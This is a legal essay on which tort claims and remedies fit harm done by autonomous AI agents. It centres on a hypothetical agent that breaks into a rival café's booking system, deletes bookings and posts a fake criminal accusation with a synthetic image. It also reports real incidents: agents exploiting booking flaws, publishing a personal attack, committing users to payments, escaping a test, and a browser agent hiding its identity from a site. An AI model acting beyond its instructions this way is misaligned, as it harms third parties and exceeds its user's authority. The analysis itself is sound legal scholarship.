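# Property, dignity and tort claims for harm done by AI, and which remedies still work when an autonomous agent did it

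## What does the choice of legal framing decide?

Tort law lets a person who has suffered harm seek a remedy in court from whoever is legally responsible, even if the two never had a contract. Its rules developed through cases about trespassers, careless drivers, newspapers and faulty goods. AI systems now book, buy, write and post with little supervision, and some have done harm that nobody asked for, but few legislatures have written rules for this. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how existing law treats AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. They wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body that explains how English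 law applies to new technology. The law firm Slaughter and May reads their statement as showing that courts can handle such harm by extending old rules in small steps.

A victim has to fit a new kind of event into an existing legal category, or framing. The four most important framings are interference with property, injury to dignity, failure of care (negligence) and product defect. Dignity here means what lawyers call personality rights, the protected interests in one's reputation, privacy, image, voice and identity. One event can fit several framings, and the choice between them determines whom the victim sues, what the victim must prove and what remedies a court can grant.

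The choice of legal label matters more in some countries than in others. Herbots, in *Legal Principles of Civil Liability in European and Common Law*, contrasts European law, with its general principle that a wrongdoer must repair the damage, with the common law, which has separate torts, each with its own definition and elements. A claimant in London who pleads the wrong tort can lose on facts that would have won under another, which is less likely to happen in Paris. Germany is somewhere between the two, because the main negligence provision of its civil code lists the interests it protects, and purely financial loss is not on the list.

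### The café and the agent

Suppose somebody tells an AI agent to win more bookings than the café next door. Without any human asking it to, the agent gets into that café's booking system and deletes 400 bookings, which costs the owner 12,000 euros. It then posts a synthetic image of her and a false claim that she has a criminal conviction, which nobody asked for either.

The example is invented, but both parts of it resemble real incidents. In August 2026 an Australian man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's place and removed a stranger, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals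 and cyber security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it. The posts in the example resemble a case from February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses that case to ask who is responsible for words no human reviewed.

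An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems without a human approving each step. The developer trains the model, the operator configures and runs the agent, and the user gives it a task. One person may fill all three roles, and someone who runs their own booking assistant is probably both operator and user. Other parties can also be involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider and raises the question of which actor should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model that somebody else hosts.

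Yao explains that an agent breaks the user's instruction into subgoals, picks tools, looks at the results and revises the subgoals, and that at any of these points it can depart from what the user meant or the developer expected. One man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and by morning it had agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He had chosen to use the agent and could look to a contract with its supplier. The café owner had not chosen to use an agent or signed any contract, so her case belongs to tort.

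### The parts of a claim

A private claim starts from an interest that courts protect, such as the claimant's body, property or reputation. Money alone is the weakest basis for a claim, because courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's person or property. Much of the café owner's loss may be of this kind.

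The claimant then needs a defendant that is a human being or an organisation with legal personality, and an AI agent is neither. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by another person, such as an employee. Slaughter and May conclude that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does, because the tool is not a person, though an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses it. This need not leave a gap in liability. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a white paper in which the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate status, which is whether the agent is a legal person, from attribution, which is to whom the law assigns its conduct. A court can decide attribution without deciding status.

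An attribution rule makes a person legally responsible for an event. Under the European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* (2005), damage may be attributed to the person whose fault caused it, whose abnormally dangerous activity caused it, or whose auxiliary caused it within the scope of the auxiliary's functions. National laws add other grounds, including publication (for defamation), supply of a defective product, and ownership or control of a thing. Some of these grounds depend on fault. In negligence, as Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains, the injured party must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, even a careful defendant is liable. Whether software can count as a person's "auxiliary" is an open question. If it can, that person could be liable for damage the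 software causes within the scope of its functions.

Claimants must prove causation separately. In English law a person is usually liable only for loss that would not have happened but for that person's act or omission, and only if no intervening act breaks the chain of causation. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer could be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Most of the dispute may be about that exception. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the AI acted autonomously. Lee and colleagues point out that the statute preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability and creates no strict liability.

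The last part is the remedy, which is what a court or authority can give, usually money. A court can also order the removal of a post or the deletion of data, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, with penalties for disobedience. Sometimes it can order disgorgement, which makes the wrongdoer give up any gains from the wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost.

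### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Scholars still classify remedies using terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). When interests conflict, as when one neighbour wants to make noise and another wants silence, the state has to decide who prevails. Calabresi and Melamed call what the winner receives an entitlement. The state also has to decide whether to protect that entitlement with a property rule, a liability rule or a rule of inalienability.

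Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. A homeowner, for example, can turn down every offer. Under a liability rule, somebody may take or destroy the entitlement and pay a value that a court or other public body sets, as happens with road accidents. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes this as the power to "compel transfers to themselves and pay damages". Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell the entitlement at all. Calabresi and Melamed's examples are a kidney and one's own freedom.

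Their case for the middle rule, which lets a stranger take first and pay later, is the difficulty of bargaining. Suppose 100,000 people in a town would each pay 100 dollars for a park, 10 million in all, on land that 1,000 owners value at 8,000 dollars a plot, 8 million in all. Everybody could gain, but if enough owners hold out for more than 10,000 dollars, hoping for a share of the spare 2 million, there will be no park. Compulsory purchase at a publicly fixed price prevents this, though it may underpay an owner with a sentimental attachment to the place. Accidents are the extreme case, since no driver can negotiate beforehand with everyone he might hit. *Optional Law in Property* recounts how later economists disputed the claim that property rules are more efficient when bargaining is easy, and how property scholars replied that the critics' examples are not really property law. This dispute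 does not undermine the three categories.

The four framings map only roughly onto property rules, liability rules and inalienability. Negligence looks like a liability rule, except that a careful defendant pays nothing. Calabresi and Melamed would say that when a loss stays where it falls, the state has given the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability and will protect it. Product liability is also a liability rule, with an element of inalienability where the law forbids sellers to contract out of it. The property framing suggests a property rule, and an order to keep out of the booking system would be one. For the 400 bookings already lost, the owner can probably get only money at a court's valuation, so the same framing works as a property rule for future harm and a liability rule for past harm. Dignity fits worst. A person can license her image for an advertisement under a property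 rule, but a false accusation of crime has no market price, so a court awarding damages for it has to choose an amount without one.

"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" argues that charging a thief only the value of what he took would let anyone turn a property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law adds an "undefinable kicker" to that value. A careless driver escapes the kicker because he knew only that he was going to drive, and could not have bargained with a victim he had yet to meet. An agent that empties a neighbouring café's booking system resembles both cases. To the café it looks like theft, because the operator could have dealt with a single identified victim next door. To the operator it looks like an accident, because he knew only that he was setting an agent to work. Treating it as theft gives a court reason to award more than the café's loss of 12,000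 euros, while treating it as an accident makes that sum enough.

### What each framing covers

The table shows how each framing, on its face, treats each of the owner's losses, before considering who the defendant is. The last column follows the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which member states must carry into national law by December 2026.

| The owner's loss | Property | Dignity | Negligence | Product defect (EU) |
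|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 deleted booking records | Yes, if the court treats the data or the computer as property | No | Doubtful: is lost data property damage? | No: business data |
| 12,000 euros of lost income | Yes, as a result of the interference | Only custom lost through the posts | Doubtful: may be pure economic loss | No |
| False claim of a conviction | No | Yes (defamation) | Rarely | Only for psychological injury that follows |
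| Synthetic image | Only where a likeness counts as property | Yes | Rarely | Only for psychological injury that follows |

The product column is nearly empty because the directive, although it treats software and AI as "products" and makes their producers strictly liable, covers only death, personal injury, damage to property in personal use and loss of data outside professional use. A café's bookings are none of these. English law is narrower still on Slaughter and May's account, with strict product liability probably relevant to AI only inside physical goods such as household appliances. A product claim would spare the café any argument about care, but it offers almost no remedy for this loss.

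No single framing covers all of her loss, and the people drafting the rules have divided the subject in the same way. The American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law US judges often follow, has a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that deals with bodily injury and property damage. Defamation, privacy and copyright go to other projects.

The legal framing also determines who the defendant is. Under existing American law, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it, manufacturers are liable for defects and users for negligent use. This is why there is interest in changing the framing by statute. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, would designate frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and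 several liability along the supply chain, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the firms responsible.

### From a claim to a remedy

Interface finds that agents make it harder to identify the harm, tie it to a responsible actor, and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. Those steps lead to a judgment, which must still be enforced. To get any remedy, the café owner needs a defendant within reach, an attribution rule that the facts satisfy, proof of cause, and something to enforce against, such as a bank balance, an insurance policy, a server, or an account that can be closed. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay what a court awards "judgment-proof."

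Proving cause may be easier than the opacity of AI suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that when an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event without looking inside the system. The deleted bookings might support a similar inference if the café's records show where the intruder came from.

How many of the four the owner has depends heavily on who was running the agent.

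- Case A: the agent is a laboratory's own and escaped from a test. Developer, operator and user are one company, with an address and money. The 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is of this kind.
- Case B: a known operator runs the agent, perhaps the rival café, which may have very little to pay with.
- Case C: the operator is anonymous. The posts and the damage are there, and no name goes with them.
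- Case D: the agent is still running and nobody is in charge of it, say because the operator has died and the hosting fees continue to go out of an account.

A lawsuit in her own name is only one route. The customers who lost their tables are unlikely to sue individually over a meal, but a class action, where the law allows it, combines many small claims into one that a lawyer will take. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that such firms can act almost as "private attorneys general" while Congress is in gridlock. Attorneys general, the chief law officers of American states, can also open their own cases, and more than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Regulators can impose fines, including now under the EU's AI Act for certain failures to disclose or label AI-generated content, but the money normally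 goes to the government, not the victim.

The remaining route is to send a notice to the platform that carries the material. This is attractive in cases C and D because the victim can reach the platform even when they can't reach the operator. The American Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove validly reported material within 48 hours. It applies to intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, so whether the café owner can use it depends on what the picture shows. The Act does not cover the false claim of a conviction posted beside the picture.

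## What can a victim win by saying the agent interfered with property?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but a property right binds everyone. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, and Perplexity's brief, as summarised in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, says Amazon has acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind only its own users. The café owner has no contract to rely on, but if the booking system or the records in it are hers, she needs neither a contract nor proof that anyone owed her a duty of care.

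Property claims also offer attractive remedies. A court can order the defendant to stay away. For some kinds of property, it can also award a fixed sum without proof of loss, order the destruction of copies, or make the defendant surrender profits. The remedies available depend on the claim. Two old torts protect chattels (movable things). Victims of unauthorised computer access can sue under two statutes: the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Copyright protects creative works, and the right of publicity protects the commercial use of a person's name or likeness. The table gives the American rules because most of the litigation is in the United States.

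| Claim | What the claimant needs | The defendant's state of mind | Money | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Possession of a thing, and harm to it or loss of its use | Meant to use or interfere with it | The harm done | Injunction |
| Conversion | Possession of a thing, or a right to possess it | Meant to take control of it | Its full value | Sometimes its return |
| CFAA | Usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year | Intentional access | Compensation, often for economic loss only | Injunction |
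| CDAFA | Ownership or lease of the computer or data, and some loss | Knowing access without permission | Compensation and legal fees; punitive damages for malice | Injunction |
| Copyright | Title to the work, and prompt registration for fixed sums | None, but wilfulness raises the award | $750 to $30,000 a work, up to $150,000 if wilful; or actual loss plus profits | Injunction, destruction of copies |
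| Right of publicity (California statute) | A name, voice or likeness of one's own | Knowing use | $750 or actual loss, whichever is greater, plus profits | Injunction |

### Meddling with a machine, or taking it over

American website owners revived trespass to chattels around the turn of the century to protect their servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California granted an injunction against a company whose robots queried eBay's auction site about 100,000 times a day so that shoppers could compare auctions. The queries made up only about 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received, but the judge reasoned that if he allowed them, other companies would follow, and together they could overload the servers.

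In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an unwanted electronic message is not a trespass unless it damages the computer or impairs its working, or threatens to. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Intel objected to the emails' content and the working time lost to them, but its computers worked as well as before.

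This makes the tort weak against an agent that intrudes without damaging anything. If an agent gets into a server, reads the customer list and leaves, it has probably not committed trespass to chattels in California, however alarmed the customers are. If it also deleted the list, it would at least have damaged something.

Conversion is the claim for taking over someone's goods so completely that the defendant should pay for them as if he had bought them. Courts developed it for physical objects and disagree about whether it covers data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a conversion claim for a stolen domain name in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), and New York's highest court accepted one for electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007). But in *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords refused by three votes to two to extend conversion to intangible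 things, so English claimants are in a worse position. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows English courts to recognise property in things that are neither physical objects nor legal claims, but leaves them to decide which things qualify. Crypto-tokens are the obvious candidates because only one person can control them at a time. An ordinary file is a harder case because a thief can copy it and leave the owner with the original.

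Deletion avoids that difficulty because the owner no longer has the file. On this point, property law fits the café's loss better than it fits the data leaks people usually mean when they talk about stolen data.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Under the access statutes, a claimant need not show that data is a thing. The part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on against Perplexity requires a claimant to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer (in practice almost any machine connected to the internet), did so without authorisation or beyond it, and obtained information, causing loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. Amazon's suit is the first in which a federal appeals court has applied these elements to an AI agent.

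Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Comet did not send the identifying text that would have let Amazon detect the agent and block it. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that his agents were not welcome. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer wrote again, accusing Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued days later.

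Amazon's complaint used the language of property law, saying that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). But Amazon pleaded the two access statutes, not trespass to chattels. *Intel v. Hamidi* may explain this, because an agent that shops at roughly the pace of a customer is unlikely to slow Amazon's servers.

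In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she thought the case was close. She accepted that the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to detect and block Comet proved more than 5,000 dollars in loss, which suggests that a victim can meet the loss threshold through its own defensive work. According to *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* (Ticong, 2026), her order also required Perplexity to destroy Amazon data and certify that it had complied. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it heard the appeal.

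On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The central question in the opinion, by Judge Milan Smith (2026), was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's; only the browser on the user's machine does. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and Smith held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". He also did not think Perplexity had used the tool to get in, because the user had entered Amazon's site with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity. The California claim failed for the same reason.

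Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The rule also applies in civil suits, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute and its words mean the same in both kinds of case. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to criminalize sending an agent to shop.

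The opinion is least convincing in its treatment of the court's own precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to reach Facebook through its users' accounts after a cease-and-desist letter, although the users had consented. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reads that case as letting a platform revoke a third party's access whatever its users want. Smith distinguished it partly because the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it. They had, but Power Ventures also worked through willing users. At the hearing, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a picture less favourable to Perplexity, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in.

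Liability therefore depends on which computer sends the request. This is an odd rule, since the website owner suffers the same intrusion either way. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. An agent that works from its provider's data centre, as many do, would not have Perplexity's best argument.

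Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, raises a related problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a firm whose software helped ticket brokers get seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG kept helping them. Either Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or Amazon may yet win on a different claim. Goldman expects courts to look harder at how much a provider does for its users, but it is not yet clear where they will draw the line.

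Smith limited the ruling to the access statutes and left tort claims open. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Smith had left room for a different result on a different record, so the accusation may matter as much as the shift to contract law. Before the appeal was decided, Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

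By turning to contract, Amazon gives up the main advantage of property, which is a right against strangers. It has also turned to self-help, and in the same week began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon has the engineers to enforce its boundary this way, but a café does not.

### Whose knowledge counts when an agent decides to enter?

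An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law either attributes the harm it does to a legal person or treats it as an act of God, as Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). Trespass, conversion and the access statutes all require intention or knowledge, so a claimant has to show that a human being or a company had that state of mind. At the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The panel did not have to answer, because Comet's users had told the Assistant to shop on Amazon and so wanted what Amazon complained of.

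Nobody told the café agent to open the booking system. If a court applied Smith's reasoning, the agent could not have accessed the system because it is a tool, and its provider might not have accessed it either. The user would have accessed it through the agent, but unintentionally. No single person would then satisfy every element of the statute, even though each element was present.

Tort law does not require an intention to do harm, which helps the victim a little. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), an Illinois court made hunters pay for a dog they had shot in the honest belief that it was a wolf. They had meant to shoot that animal, and their mistake about what it was did not excuse them. When a laboratory's agent escapes from a hacking exercise (case A), the staff meant it to break into a different computer. That is closer to a bullet that misses its target and accidentally hits a dog in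 the next field, so the claim belongs to negligence or to liability for owning the agent.

American tort law also treats a person as intending a result when he knows that it is substantially certain to follow. An operator who restarts his agent after watching it break into one competitor's system after another probably meets this test, while a first-time user does not. If an operator knows only that agents of this kind sometimes break in somewhere, most courts would probably call him reckless or careless, which is not enough for trespass.

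Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at the programmer's state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate during a malfunction, and the exchange argued that the buyers' mistake made the trades void. The court asked what the programmer knew and had in mind up to the time of the trades. That test works for deterministic software, which does what its programmer set it to do, but it doesn't fit a general-purpose agent, whose developer has never heard of the café.

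The most practical solution is to give the operator that knowledge by sending a letter telling him to stop. After *Power Ventures*, access that continues after such a letter counts as knowing, which is why Amazon sent one. The café owner could do the same if the agent keeps coming back, and the operator could no longer claim ignorance once the letter arrived. The letter would not help with the 400 bookings she has already lost, though, and she cannot send one if the operator is anonymous. Even a successful claim may not bring much money. Facebook's damages from Power Ventures came to about 80,000 dollars after years of litigation.

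### Copyright and the Bartz settlement

Unlike the other property claims, copyright infringement does not depend on state of mind. A person who copies a protected work infringes even if he did not know that anybody owned it, though an American court may then reduce the fixed award, called statutory damages, to 200 dollars a work. These awards make copyright the strongest of the property claims, because the owner does not have to prove that she lost anything.

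In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was lawful as fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It then agreed to destroy those files and pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees. The settlement covered only past conduct and did not affect the trained models. Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September 2025.

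The range of possible statutory damages explains why Anthropic settled. At the minimum of 750 dollars per work, 482,000 works would have cost it about 360 million dollars even if no author had lost any money. At the maximum for wilful infringement, the bill would have been about 72 billion. The gap between seven million files and 482,000 works also shows how much title matters. Some files were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded books that were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and their authors received nothing for the same copying.

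*Bartz* is a poor guide to harm that nobody chose, because people at Anthropic decided to download the books. When an agent copies something unbidden, a court has to decide who made the copy. Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, in which the court held that customers of a cable company's remote recording service made the recordings, since they pressed the button. An autonomous agent may make a copy without anyone pressing a button. A copyright plaintiff doesn't have to prove what the defendant knew, but does have to prove that the defendant did the copying, so the difficulty that defeated Amazon can also arise in a copyright claim.

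### Owning one's face, and owning one's data

The right of publicity turns a likeness into something close to property. A federal appeals court in New York recognised it in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), a dispute between chewing-gum companies over baseball players' photographs, and said it did not matter whether the right was called "property". Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which was aimed at AI imitations and also covers voices, does call it property. A property right lets a person license her image and stop unlicensed use. England has no right of publicity, so when Topshop sold T-shirts with Rihanna's photograph on them, she had to argue that buyers would think she had endorsed them.

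California's statute covers the use of a likeness in products or for advertising or selling. It was written for celebrities whose faces others want to exploit, and it is poorly suited to pictures meant to humiliate.

Facts about a person are further from property. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that nobody can copyright facts, so a telephone company could not stop a competitor from copying the names and numbers in its directory. Some scholars think the law should create ownership of personal data. Lawrence Lessig, in *Privacy as Property* (2002), argued for what Calabresi and Melamed would call a property rule, so that companies would have to ask people before using their data. Ownership would also spare victims from proving harm, which is where many privacy suits fail.

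Pamela Samuelson made the main objection to treating personal data as property in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000). People can sell what they own, and the buyer of ordinary property can resell it to anyone, so a person who signed away her data for a discount would have less protection than before. It is also unclear who would own the data. A restaurant booking for two concerns the diner, the companion and the café, and giving any one of them a veto would limit how the others could use it. Courts have also been wary. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), the California Supreme Court refused to let a patient sue for conversion over cells that his doctors had taken and turned into a valuable cell line, partly because researchers who later used the cells innocently would also have been liable, but it let him sue his doctor for not telling him about the research.

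The objections to property claims seem stronger, at least for harm done by agents. Ownership helps against a company that could have asked permission and did not. An agent that strays into a database would not have negotiated for access, and the person whose records it exposes needs someone to be liable, whether or not she owned the records.

### The café owner's property claims

The café's claim for the lost bookings depends on where they were stored. If they were on a computer in the back office, the café's owner possesses the damaged computer and can sue for trespass to chattels, and in New York perhaps for conversion. Many cafés rent their booking system from a platform, which then owns the damaged server and holds the trespass claim. However, the Ninth Circuit held in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) that a person can sue under the CFAA without owning or controlling the computer.

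Another CFAA provision suits her better than the one Amazon used. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and so causes damage and loss, even if they did not intend the damage. "Damage" includes making data unavailable. Her costs of investigating and rebuilding the records count towards the 5,000-dollar threshold. Lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service, and the operator's lawyers would argue that deleting 400 bookings did not interrupt service because the system kept running.

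If she gets past these points, she can recover the cost of restoring the records and perhaps the 12,000 euros in lost income. Many negligence claimants could expect less for the same loss, but her lost income follows from damage to something the law protects. Her claim then depends on the operator's state of mind, and the best evidence of that is probably the agent's log. If the log shows that the rival café's manager saw a step such as "log in to competitor's booking system" and let the agent continue, she has a case. If he was asleep, a court would have to read "intentionally" very broadly to find in her favor.

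She may have a copyright claim over the synthetic image if the agent worked from a photograph, but the copyright in a portrait normally belongs to the photographer. Even if she took the picture herself, she is unlikely to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office, so she would have to prove her loss or the operator's profit. Under California's publicity statute, she could argue that the agent used her face to sell a rival's coffee. That argument is not absurd given what the user had asked for, but the statute requires knowing use, and she might recover 750 dollars. Property law gives her no remedy for the false claim of a conviction.

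## What can a victim win by saying the agent injured their dignity?

The false claim about a conviction would wrong the café owner even if she never lost a customer. She would have to sue for that wrong under defamation or privacy law, or under the general right of personality that many countries outside the common law recognise. Lost income can make an award larger, but a claimant can often win without having lost any.

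### Personality as a legal interest

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for separating personality from wealth in *The Right to Privacy* (1890), when portable cameras and gossip columns were new. English judges had barred people from publishing others' private letters, on the ground that this protected the writer's property. Warren and Brandeis pointed out that letters with no market value got the same protection, and concluded that the judges must have been protecting something else, "inviolate personality". They also thought that a publisher's lack of malice should be no defence, but American constitutional law later took the opposite view.

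In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser reviewed more than 300 American privacy cases and sorted them into four torts. They cover intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising private facts, putting a person in a false light, and using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage (the root of the right of publicity). An agent's conduct could look like any of these, but intrusion requires intention, which raises the same difficulty as trespass. The synthetic image of the café owner fits false light best, but some states, including New York, do not recognise that tort.

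In *The Social Foundations of Defamation Law* (1986), Robert Post found three ideas of reputation in the cases. Reputation can be property, which people earn through work and which money can replace. It can be honour, which comes with a social position and calls for public vindication. Or it can be dignity, the respect that members of a community owe one another. The property idea alone cannot explain why common-law courts presume damage when someone falsely accuses another person of a crime. The café owner has lost both property and dignity in Post's sense, because the accusation drives away customers and marks her as someone her neighbours should avoid.

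Other legal systems start from a general right, such as the right of personality that German courts derived after the Second World War from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice awarded 10,000 marks to a brewery owner and amateur show-jumper because a company had used his picture to advertise a sexual tonic. The lower court had given him the fee he could have charged for the picture. The Federal Court rejected that reasoning because he would not have agreed at any price, and compensated him for the humiliation instead.

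Article 9 of the French Civil Code gives everyone a right to respect for private life, and since 1996 France's highest civil court has allowed compensation for a violation without separate proof of loss. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a book on personality rights that forbids falsifying a person's likeness with information technology and extends similar protection to voices. A victim there can demand an apology, and if the wrongdoer refuses, the court can publish the judgment at their expense. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after companies made a synthetic voice from her recordings without her consent.

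A general right of personality, as in German law, suits new kinds of injury because the claimant does not have to find a tort that matches. An insulting synthetic picture that is neither sexual nor commercial, and that nobody believes to be real, could fit none of Prosser's four privacy torts. A German court would weigh the victim's right against the publisher's freedom of expression.

### Why American law requires fault

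Common-law defamation did not originally require fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a supposedly fictional churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award although the newspaper said it had never heard of him. A model does something similar when it invents a crime and attaches a real name to it, so English law already has a precedent for unintentional libel.

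The US Supreme Court changed the rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), holding that a public official cannot win damages for a falsehood about his official conduct unless the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this "actual malice", although it does not require spite, and the court soon extended it to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the court let states choose their own standard for private individuals as long as they required some fault, which in practice means at least negligence. *Gertz* also requires actual malice for presumed or punitive damages, though the court relaxed this in 1985 for speech on purely private matters.

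Because these rules come from the First Amendment, neither a state legislature nor Congress can remove them by statute. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the claimant must still prove fault. Courts would probably strike down a statute making AI companies strictly liable for false statements about public figures.

A court could get around this by holding that the constitutional rules do not cover words that no human chose. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But *Sullivan* was meant to protect publishers from the fear of ruinous awards, and a company that publishes machine-written text can have that fear too. Alternatively, a victim could give up damages. Justice Byron White suggested in 1985 that the Supreme Court should have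 limited awards instead of making liability so hard to prove. An official could then have obtained a judgment that the story was false. Someone whom an agent falsely reported as having a criminal conviction might want that judgment more than money.

### Whose mind can be at fault

Actual malice normally means that somebody had serious doubts about a statement and published it anyway. When a model generates a statement and sends it straight to a reader, no employee has seen it, let alone doubted it. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court wrote that an organisation's state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. A claimant cannot establish actual malice by combining the model's words with the company's general awareness that models make mistakes.

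The radio host Mark Walters brought a similar claim, for defamation, against OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said Walters was accused of defrauding and embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot's information might be wrong. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up, but he had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. Cason did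 not find negligence either, which OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn credit to the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn about them.

*Walters* is less useful to an operator whose agent posts on the open web. The ruling concerned one reader, who had asked the question himself and seen the warnings. People who come across a post about the café owner have seen no warning and may not know a machine wrote it.

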